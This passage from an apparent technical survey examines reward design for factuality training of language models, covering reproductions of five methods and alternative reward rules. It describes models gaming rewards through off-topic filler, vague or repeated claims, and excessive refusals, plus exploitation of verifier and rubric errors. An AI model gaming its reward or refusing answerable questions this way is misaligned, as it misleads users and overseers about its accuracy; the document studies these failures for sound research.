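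## What trained models gave up to raise the sum

A rising weighted sum doesn't show which qualities of the answers got worse. Suppose a trained model's answers become slightly less accurate and much better liked, and both scores record this correctly. The developer accepted that trade by choosing the weights, and different weights would undo it. If the verifier instead misses new errors in the answers, the model is exploiting a fault in the factuality score. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *reward gaming*, and changing the weights doesn't repair the fault. A developer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether an error-free verifier and judge would still give the new answers the higher total.

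A model can also lose a quality that neither score measures, such as the specificity of its claims, without lowering the total.

### Five methods on one base model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers. For fact-seeking instructions, it treats the answer with higher precision as the better one.
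- FactAlign labels answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, using F1@100 for whole answers.
- KnowRL uses GRPO on short questions and adds up rewards for format, a correct answer and accurate reasoning.
- FAITH uses PPO on short questions and puts an estimate of whether the model knows the answer into the prompt.
- The method of Chen and colleagues uses the sum of precision, detail and a judge's verdict.

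Only the last of these methods combines a preference reward with a factuality score for long answers. None of the five fully reproduced in the original set-ups. Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and used VeriScore to score the results on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. Precision in the table is in percent, and "relevant only" means precision after a language model has filtered out claims that don't address the prompt.

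| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | Relevant only | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | Precision | Relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 19.9 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 18.2 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 18.1 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
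| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

No method brought a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies only because its answers are a few words long. Chen and colleagues' method raised F1 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 after relevance filtering. This gain is statistically significant when $K$ is 20 but not when it is 23.

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they look. Amatya and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of all the parameters, and they trained each method once. They trained Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training. In their first run of it, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. A run that barely raises the sum can't show what a model gives up to raise it. The reproduction therefore neither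 confirms nor refutes the 23-point gain in precision that Chen and colleagues reported, and it is better evidence of which responses the reward scores highly than of what full training does.

### Facts about the wrong subject

When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early model from Chen and colleagues gave one fact about him and then lectured on immigration law. Amatya and colleagues also saw answers go off topic in their first run, which left the judge's verdict out of the reward. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The verifier found support for claims such as that garden designers consider the climate, and the precision term was 0.93. The model scored 0.84 for describing the Shaolin Temple when asked about a humorist called Shaolin, and 0.67 for giving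 the life of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa.

The precision term makes up for the lost relevance in these answers. Both scores are correct, since the claims are mostly true and the judge did not prefer any of these answers to the reference answer. But the judge's verdict can add only 0.1 to the full reward. If the model honestly replies that it knows of no such designer, the reply contains no checkable claims, so its precision term is 0 and its total is at most 0.1.

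A heavier preference weight could reverse the ranking. Suppose another answer keeps to Suarez's life, has a precision term of 0.34 and wins the comparison. It beats the lecture on garden design only if $\mu$, the weight on the verdict, is above 0.59. At that weight, a win would also offset 17 unsupported claims in a 29-claim answer, instead of three. The honest reply would need a weight above 0.93 to beat the lecture. Raising the weight can therefore restore relevance, but at these weights a model could give up much of its accuracy to win the comparison and still gain reward.

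A verifier that counted only relevant claims would address the problem more directly, and Amatya and colleagues suggest studying such rewards. In their evaluation, relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that answered at length. These drops are upper bounds because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and where they agreed with each other, the filter was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. Training a policy with this filter would therefore also teach it to leave out many relevant facts.

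Filler claims are common with or without this reward. Amatya and colleagues found them in 36 percent of the biographies from the method of Chen and colleagues, and in up to 46 percent of those from other methods that give long answers. Training with the weighted sum did not clearly increase filler in this short run. By the filter's count, the average number of filler claims went from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography and from 4.0 to 4.4 per Alpaca-Fact answer.

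The reward did rise with the number of filler claims in a biography, but that pattern comes from comparing answers to different prompts. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the pattern doesn't exactly measure the incentive in training. The earlier formula for adding one claim is better evidence of that incentive. The best evidence for the effect of a full-length run is still the drop in win rate when Chen and colleagues trained without the judge. Amatya and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from adding the judge, but their run had a tenth of the training, which may be too little to show one.

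### Shorter answers and refusals

Chen and colleagues warn that training for precision tends to shorten answers, because a model can state one fact correctly far more easily than fifty. In their experiments, the model lost detail during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest precision. This raised the model's precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent but lowered its detail level from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning on precision alone then raised the detail level to 30.0.

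In the reproduction, too, supervised fine-tuning cut the number of supported claims in a biography from 12.0 to 10.3, and reinforcement learning then lowered it only slightly, to 10.1. A developer who compares only the first and last models may blame the reward weights for a loss caused mostly by the choice of training examples.

Offline training on pairs has a similar weakness. The more accurate of two answers is often shorter because it omits false statements, so the model may learn brevity instead of accuracy. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by about a tenth or less. They chose the pairs for precision, with no term for preference. The offline model almost matched the main model's precision, 67.8 against 68.1 percent, but its win rate was 37.8 percent against 54.4.

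FAITH's supervised stage trains on the short reference answers to quiz questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact is 10.1 percent, mostly because answers without checkable claims are scored as zero. Excluding those answers raises it to 78.1 percent. FAITH's reward includes neither a detail term nor a preference reward, either of which would penalize three-word biographies.

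A model can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. KnowRL's correctness term gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, attempting the question earns $3p-1$ on average, so refusing is better when $p$ is below two thirds. The designer sets this trade directly. With a reward of $r$ for refusing, the threshold is

$$p < \frac{1+r}{3},$$

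so lowering $r$ from 1 to 0 would move it from 67 to 33 percent.

On 500 difficult short questions from SimpleQA, the published KnowRL model refused 93.0 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for its base model. Correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but the reported accuracy doesn't reflect the loss of correct answers. It rises from 2.0 to 5.7 percent because it counts only attempted questions.

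The refusal rate depends on more than the reward weights. Four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing 97 percent or more of the questions. A run with the published learning rate and a preliminary supervised stage ended at 0.2 percent. A developer who saw only one of the four runs might change the refusal reward when the learning rate or the missing supervised stage had caused the refusals.

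### Vague and repeated claims

The Bellevue answer from the beginning shows how a model can raise precision by being less specific. Suppose the model replaced the false founding claim with a claim that the hospital dates from the eighteenth century, and the number of emergency visits with "many". All five claims would probably be supported, raising precision from 0.6 to 1. The detail level would also rise, from three supported claims to five, because $S$ counts claims regardless of how informative they are. Increasing the weight on detail would therefore reward the vaguer answer.

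*Core* (2024) identifies two common tricks that raise factual precision: making vague, trivially true claims, and repeating or paraphrasing the facts most likely to be true. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

Repeating a fact can raise the score because of an extraction error; a careful verifier would count the fact once. In FactAlign's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore counted the claim that she was a community leader twice, in two versions that differed only in using "a" or "an". It also accepted bare song titles as separate supported claims in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. Changing the reward weights can't fix these mistakes, but removing duplicates before counting would fix the first.

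When a claim is vague, by contrast, the verifier correctly marks it as supported, so only the preference reward can penalise it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people, and found that the judges favoured vague answers more than people did. Giving such a judge more weight might not restore specificity, and could reduce it further.

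Vagueness is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. A model that doesn't know the year a hospital opened should name the century if it knows that. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and ranks the more specific of two correct answers higher. Because this ranking gives priority to avoiding errors, an uninformative answer can do well, so the researchers also compare their model with generic answers such as "an author".

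The five-method comparison has no such control. Amatya and colleagues counted claims and checked their relevance but didn't measure specificity. Chen and colleagues didn't measure it either, so a rise in their detail level could come partly from facts whose absence a reader would hardly notice.

### True claims that the verifier rejects

To estimate the verifier's error rate, two researchers on Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw the search results but not the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two gave the same label, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, so the search results supported about a third of the rejected claims.

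The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which the verifier accepted 12.0, or 43 percent. If the audit's error rates applied to all these claims, the search results would support about 17 of them, or 62 percent. This is a rough estimate because the audit balanced accepted and rejected claims, and its error rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

Like VeriScore, the audit counts a claim as unsupported when the search results are inconclusive, so it also understates how many true claims the verifier rejects.

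The source of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supported, fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent. FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, and the difference with Wikipedia was significant for the method of Chen and colleagues.

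These errors reward a policy for dropping true claims that are hard to verify. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of a fact about an obscure person, and the verifier would accept it half the time if it is true and almost never if it is false. The claim then has about a 45 percent chance of passing. In an answer with 20 of 29 claims supported, a claim that doesn't affect the judge needs a 67 percent chance of passing to raise precision. The reward therefore favours leaving out this fact, which the reader may not find elsewhere, and including a platitude that is certain to pass.

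A heavier preference weight or a reward term for detail can lower the threshold for including a claim, but it lowers it equally for a true detail and an invented one that the judge scores just as highly. Better evidence and a more accurate verifier would distinguish the two.

The audit didn't measure whether training shifted answers towards facts that are easier to find. A developer could test this by having experts use books and archives to check a sample of the models' claims from before and after training.

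### Accuracy given up for style

There was evidence that preference rewards can favour style over truth before researchers tried adding a factuality score, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews it. People's preferred answers in preference datasets tend to be longer, so reward models learn to score longer answers higher. Human annotators also systematically reward sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter the user. In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. People approved of the models' answers more often, although accuracy barely changed.

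In a reproduction of FLAME, Amatya and colleagues measured the trade-off between preference and factuality in both directions. They trained Llama-2 70B, a larger and older model, on two kinds of preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning. FActScore is in percent, and the win rate is against the model in the second row.

| Training | FActScore on biographies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 53.9 | 26.1 |
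| Supervised, then general preference pairs | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| FLAME (both stages adapted for factuality) | 54.2 | 37.7 |

Training on the general pairs made the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefer the model's answers much more often, but lowered FActScore by 2.3 points. FLAME avoided the loss in factuality, but its answers were preferred less often. The original FLAME paper had reported a win rate of 51.2 percent and concluded that factuality training did not reduce helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute other reward models for the unreleased originals and ran each version only once, so the size of the tradeoff is uncertain. These figures also don't show whether the judge missed the extra errors or detected them and still preferred the answers. A developer could adjust the tradeoff with confidence only if the judge had detected the errors.

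Length bias differs between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favoured verbose answers, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalized them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two ways of removing length bias that also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Its main argument is that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting one bias can push the policy towards another. Removing a bonus for length may therefore lead to more headings or flattery.

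People may actually prefer structured text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models came closer to human choices on structured formatting than on any other feature tested. If people do want lists, a policy that learns to write them isn't exploiting an error in the reward model, and lowering the preference weight is a reasonable way to limit how much accuracy the policy gives up for them. Jargon is different because the reward models diverged much further from human choices on it.

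How well a preference reward detects a false claim also depends on where the claim appears. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of matching answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, inserting a factual error in one and a correct statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o, acting as judge, was less accurate on longer answers and on errors in the middle. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was less sensitive to length but detected errors best near the end. The paper tested only these two models in this way, and many factual answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens. In longer reports, though, a policy could learn that an invented claim lowers the reward less in some places than in others.

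Tests with inserted errors may also be too easy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared errors that models made naturally with errors they made when instructed to. Reward models had the most difficulty when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, although the way the test was built made little difference overall. A policy in training produces natural errors, so a reward model's accuracy on inserted ones may overstate the protection it gives.

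### Errors that training amplifies

Even a very accurate score can fail if its rare mistakes follow a pattern. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids. They built a reward function from a million labelled examples, deliberately mislabelling 0.05 percent of them. Every mislabelled grid ended in 7, and no other grid did. The reward function was right on 99.3 percent of test examples. After reinforcement learning, about 85 percent of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 percent were valid. A model trained only to imitate the examples labelled correct, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 percent of the time.

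This is a toy task with an artificial error, and Pang and colleagues tuned the KL penalty for the highest reward. It still shows that 97 percent accuracy on accepted claims isn't enough to rule out exploitation. If the other 3 percent have something in common, such as an attribution to a real but irrelevant source, a policy may learn to use it often. VeriScore's tendency to reject too much gives some protection here. In the audit, it wrongly rejected claims, which encourages omission, much more often than it made the wrong acceptances that encourage invention.

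An experiment on medical answers separates faults in the verifier from faults in the reward's design. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. The verifier, a language model, checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. After training, three stronger models checked the same criteria, so any difference between their scores and the verifier's came from the change of verifier.

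The weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the stronger panel on 82.9 percent of the criteria before training. During training, its mistakes made up a growing share of the model's gains. All three panel members rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria at first and 65 percent by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely implied the required claim, and changing the criteria's weights would not have corrected these errors.

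Using the better checker did not protect the answers' quality. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They rated five qualities and each answer overall from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
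| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the rubrics, in which 90.2 percent of the weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 8.6 percent rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The evidence for that cause is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. The judges without the rubric also had instructions to pay special attention to false claims. Using a rubric differs from adding a factuality score to a preference reward, but a detail term likewise rewards an answer for what it includes.

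Reweighting might help here, because criteria against errors already exist and could count for more. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this but haven't done so. Reweighting could solve only part of the problem, since a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every falsehood a longer answer might add.

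## Alternatives to adding: thresholds, constraints and all-or-nothing rewards

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in the preference reward can offset any loss of accuracy. Developers who don't want some of these tradeoffs can change how the scores are combined instead of changing the weights. They can give the preference reward only to accurate answers, set a minimum for average factuality, transform the scores so that gains count for less when a score is already high, or reward an answer only if a verifier finds no error in it.

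The two 29-claim answers that tied under Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward show how these rules differ. The "careful" answer has 27 supported claims but loses the judge's comparison, while the "popular" answer has 24 and wins. Their smoothed precisions, $f = S/(T+1)$, are 0.9 and 0.8. The reward is $f + 0.1v$, where $v$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so both answers score 0.9.

### Paying for preference only above a threshold

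A *conditioned reward* counts only if another reward reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r = f + 0.1\,v\;\mathbb{1}[f \ge t].$$

With $t = 0.85$, the careful answer still gets 0.9, but the popular one gets 0.8 because it no longer gets a reward for winning. With $t = 0.75$, both answers meet the threshold and tie again.

The exchange rate now depends on how accurate the answer is. Below the threshold it is zero, so winning adds nothing to the reward. At or above the threshold it is the same as in the plain sum, so a winning answer with 26 supported claims ties with a losing answer with 29. Going from 25 to 26 supported claims crosses the threshold and raises a winning answer's reward from 0.833 to 0.967, four times the normal gain from one more claim.

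This jump rewards any means of getting past the threshold. The popular answer could drop two of its five unsupported claims, which would help the reader and bring $f$ to 24/28, or 0.857. Or it could keep all five and add ten filler claims, for an $f$ of 34/40, or 0.85. If each version still wins the comparison, they earn almost the same reward, 0.957 and 0.950. On an obscure subject, where no answer reaches the threshold, the preference reward has no influence, so nothing penalizes an off-topic answer.

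Conditioning can also favor inaccurate answers, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the conditioned reward is 0 when the answer misses the threshold. If a reward model gives most answers to a prompt negative scores, an accurate answer might keep its preference score of −2 while an inaccurate one gets 0. To prevent this, a developer has to shift the preference scores above zero before conditioning them.

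The table compares two changes to the length reward in mathematics, giving it only to correct answers, as Liu and colleagues do, and lowering its weight. The figures are percentages averaged over five benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.0 percent, and 54.2 percent of its answers exceeded the length limit.

| Weight on length | Plain reward: accuracy | Plain: too long | Conditioned reward: accuracy | Conditioned: too long |
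|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.8 | 0.2 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 68.7 | 0.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 0.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 69.3 | 1.6 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

Cutting the weight to a quarter raised accuracy by half a point, while conditioning at full weight raised it by 1.6 points. With plain GRPO, conditioning at full weight left average accuracy unchanged at 68.3 percent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.9 to 10.7 percent.

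The comparison isn't quite fair to reweighting, because the conditioned models also wrote more long answers. A plain weight below 0.25, which Liu and colleagues didn't try, might have had a similar effect. The rule does change the incentive, though. If $q_{\text{short}}$ and $q_{\text{long}}$ are again the chances of solving a problem within and beyond the limit, and $w$ is the weight on length, running over now raises the expected reward when

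$$q_{\text{long}} > (1+w)\,q_{\text{short}}.$$

At $w=1$, running over is favoured only if the extra length doubles the chance of success. On a hard problem, raising that chance from 10 to 25 percent is enough. The plain sum at the same weight never favours running over.

These results may not carry over to factuality. In mathematics, a program can check a final answer almost perfectly, and "correct" is an obvious threshold. Precision has no natural cut-off, and near the threshold one wrong label can determine whether a response gets the whole preference reward or none of it.

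### A factuality floor

Instead of setting a threshold for each answer, a developer can require a minimum average factuality $c$ and maximize preference subject to that:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[p] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[f] \ge c.$$

This looks like a ban on trading away accuracy. The usual way to solve such a problem, however, is to attach a price $\eta \ge 0$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to any shortfall. Training then maximizes

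$$\mathbb{E}[\,p + \eta f\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \eta c.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so for any given $\eta$ the best policy maximizes a weighted sum, with weight 1 on preference and $\eta$ on factuality. The exchange rate is $1/\eta$. The right value of $\eta$ is zero if the best policy meets the floor without any factuality reward. Otherwise, it is the value at which the best policy just meets the floor. Such a value exists whenever some policy exceeds the floor, because developers can mix policies, which makes the set of achievable averages convex.

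A training program can find $\eta$ by raising it when a batch falls below the floor and lowering it when a batch is above:

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + a\,(c - \bar f)\big),$$

where $\bar f$ is the batch's average factuality and $a$ is a small step size.

Suppose that the careful and popular answers are the only possible ones, the starting model finds them equally likely, $p$ is the judge's verdict and $\beta$ is 0.05. Different floors then give:

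| Floor on average $f$ | Share of careful answers | Multiplier $\eta$ | Exchange rate $1/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | almost 0% | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.82 | 20% | 9.3 | 0.107 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.100 |
| 0.88 | 80% | 10.7 | 0.094 |
| 0.91 | impossible | rises without end | falls towards 0 |

The floor is easier to set than the weight. A developer who chose the weight directly would have to pick a value between 9.3 and 10.7 to avoid getting nearly all careful or nearly all popular answers. Most people would also find it easier to say what precision they want than what a win is worth. But the trained policy is still the best policy for some weighted sum, so the objections to a constant exchange rate still apply, and a wrong dose is penalized no more than a wrong date.

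The last row shows a new failure, in which $\eta$ keeps rising until preference hardly matters because the model lacks the knowledge to reach the floor. A real model has more than two possible answers, so it could then raise precision by leaving claims out or adding filler.

The average score can also meet a floor when results on a few prompts are poor. If 980 general prompts average 0.90 and 20 medication prompts average 0.50, the overall average is 0.892, which passes a floor of 0.88. A separate floor for medication would have its own multiplier, and therefore its own exchange rate between factuality and preference reward.

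Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Liu and colleagues cite, adjusts the balance between a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward during training. Neither reward measures factuality, so the method's results don't show how a factuality floor would work.

### Making gains on a good score count for less

In 2024 Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed bending each reward before adding, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They subtract a reference value from each Bradley–Terry reward and take the logarithm of the sigmoid:

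$$u = \log\sigma(r_1 - r_1^{\text{ref}}) + \log\sigma(r_2 - r_2^{\text{ref}}).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that an answer beats one with the reference score. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so $u$ rises with the chance that the answer beats the reference on both rewards, provided the two outcomes are independent.

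Precision isn't a Bradley–Terry reward, so a developer has to choose a reference value and a unit for it. If the reference value is 0.85 and one unit is 0.05, the careful answer scores +1 on factuality and the popular one scores −1. If their preference rewards are −1 and +1 relative to the reference, adding the log-sigmoids of each answer's two scores gives both a total of −1.63, so they tie.

With the log-sigmoid, the exchange rate between preference and precision is no longer constant. At the margin, one unit of preference is worth about 0.14 of precision for the careful answer, whose weakness is its style, but only 0.02 for the popular answer. In a plain sum with the same units, raising the popular answer's preference reward from +1 to +4 would make up for 4.5 further unsupported claims. With the log-sigmoid, no increase in preference could make up for even one. Chebyshev scalarization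 has a similar effect, but it counts only the larger shortfall, while the log-sigmoid still gives the stronger score a little weight.

The weakness is that factuality gains also add less to the total as an answer becomes more accurate. Correcting one of the popular answer's five errors adds 0.44, but correcting the last error in an otherwise perfect answer adds 0.08, even if that error is the dose. A higher reference value would help, but it would also push harder towards accuracy on subjects where the model can supply few facts.

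Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and reported that transforming the rewards gave substantial improvements over adding them untransformed. They tested the transform on two preference-style rewards and did not include a claim-by-claim factuality score.

### Paying only for answers without a detected error

In October 2025 Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a reward with no partial credit and no preference term. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR, is

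$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and the evidence,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each training prompt, they search the web in advance and store up to ten pages. When the policy writes an answer, a program picks the eight most relevant passages, and the language model Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. It doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

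A claim passes if the stored pages neither support nor contradict it. Whether the careful and popular answers pass therefore depends on whether the evidence contradicts any of their unsupported claims, of which the careful answer has two and the popular one has five. If each unsupported claim independently had a 6 percent chance of contradicting the evidence, the rate in Song and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, the careful answer would pass 88 percent of the time and the popular one 72 percent. While an answer contains a contradiction, correcting its other errors does not raise its reward. The judge's verdict never affects the reward, so the reward does not set how much factuality can be traded for preference.

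The KL penalty takes the place of the preference reward. Since the reward is either 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales, so the odds between two passing answers don't change. If both the careful and the popular answer pass, and the starting model wrote the popular one three times as often, the best policy does too. Chen, Asai and colleagues start from instruction-trained Qwen3 models, so the penalty preserves a style from earlier training. It can't improve that style, and it would be a poor substitute for a preference reward in a model that starts out writing badly.

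This solution still favours short answers. If every claim has a 5 percent chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 13 claims passes 51 percent of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21 percent of the time. If the two lengths were otherwise equally likely, the best policy would write the shorter answer 2.4 times as often. A refusal always passes, so the reward alone never favours attempting a question.

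In practice, training is also sensitive to $\beta$. In one test with $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

### Results against a continuous reward

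Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with two other rewards for GRPO: a VeriScore-style precision score and a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. They used realistic user prompts that call for facts. In the table, "unsupported" is the percentage of claims in long answers that lack support, and "wrong" is the percentage of short questions answered incorrectly when the model is allowed to say it doesn't know. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, adjusted for length. The last column is the average score on ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

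| Model and reward | Unsupported | Wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Quality rating | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
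| Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On the larger model, the two factuality rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts, but the model trained with VeriScore lost more than a fifth of its AlpacaEval score, while the one trained with Binary RAR lost almost none. On the smaller model, Binary RAR was clearly better on accuracy too.

Binary RAR made the 8B model more selective. Its average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The evaluation counted every unsupported claim as incorrect, including those the training reward would not have penalized, which eases the worry about the reward's narrower definition of an error. Biographies still averaged about five incorrect claims, so giving no reward to flawed answers did not make error-free ones common.

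The same model declined to answer 55.2 percent of the short questions in PopQA, which cover people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so the model had not lost the facts.

These results don't show that an all-or-nothing rule beats a weighted sum. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the share of correct claims, with no term for detail or preference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that precision alone lowers the win rate, which is why they added the judge. The VeriScore runs also stopped at 1,000 steps, about half the length of the others. The stated rule was to stop training once any benchmark had dropped by more than 10 percent, but the VeriScore model in the table had lost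 23 percent on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of its style but been less accurate.

Three variants help show which parts of the design matter. Giving a reward of 1 whenever VeriScore's precision exceeds 0.5 still lowered answer quality. Here the careful and popular answers both get 1. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict led to accurate but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the reward must both judge the answer as a whole and give no partial credit.

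### A comparison with the full sum

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward that does include terms for detail and for a judge's view of relevance. It used five models and five sets of prompts for long answers. The F1 scores, averaged over the prompt sets, were:

| Model | Before | Sum with detail and relevance | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
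| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Neither helped the two smaller Qwen models much, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had improved those models strongly. The new results differ most from the original ones on biographies, where Binary RAR had raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8 to 54.2 percent in the original experiments but lowered it from 30.7 to 29.6 percent in the new comparison.

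The gains on the Llama models came entirely from recall. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7 to about 81 percent with either reward, while its precision stayed near 63 percent. An all-or-nothing reward with no detail term probably wouldn't make answers fuller, so the cause may be another part of the training. The researchers first had to teach the Llama models to reason before answering, which could have lengthened their answers.

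*Only Say What You Know* proposes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to tune Binary RAR carefully than Binary RAR's inventors did. The comparison also leaves out how much people or judges liked the answers, which was Binary RAR's main advantage in the original tests. Still, it weakens the claim that training with an all-or-nothing reward reliably produces more accurate answers than training with a sum that has all its terms.

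### What the sum has in its favour

The best argument for a sum is that it distinguishes between almost any two answers. With precision as the reward, for example, an answer with four errors scores higher than one with five. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, and an all-or-nothing reward often gives the whole group the same score. Chen, Asai and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt. If each has a 50 percent chance of passing, all eight get the same reward less than 1 percent of the time. If the chance is 5 percent, as it might be for a long answer about an obscure person, this happens in about two groups in three, and the policy learns nothing from them.

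This objection hardly applies to the other rules. A conditioned reward still rewards precision below the threshold, and a factuality floor and the log-sigmoid both respond to every change in either score.

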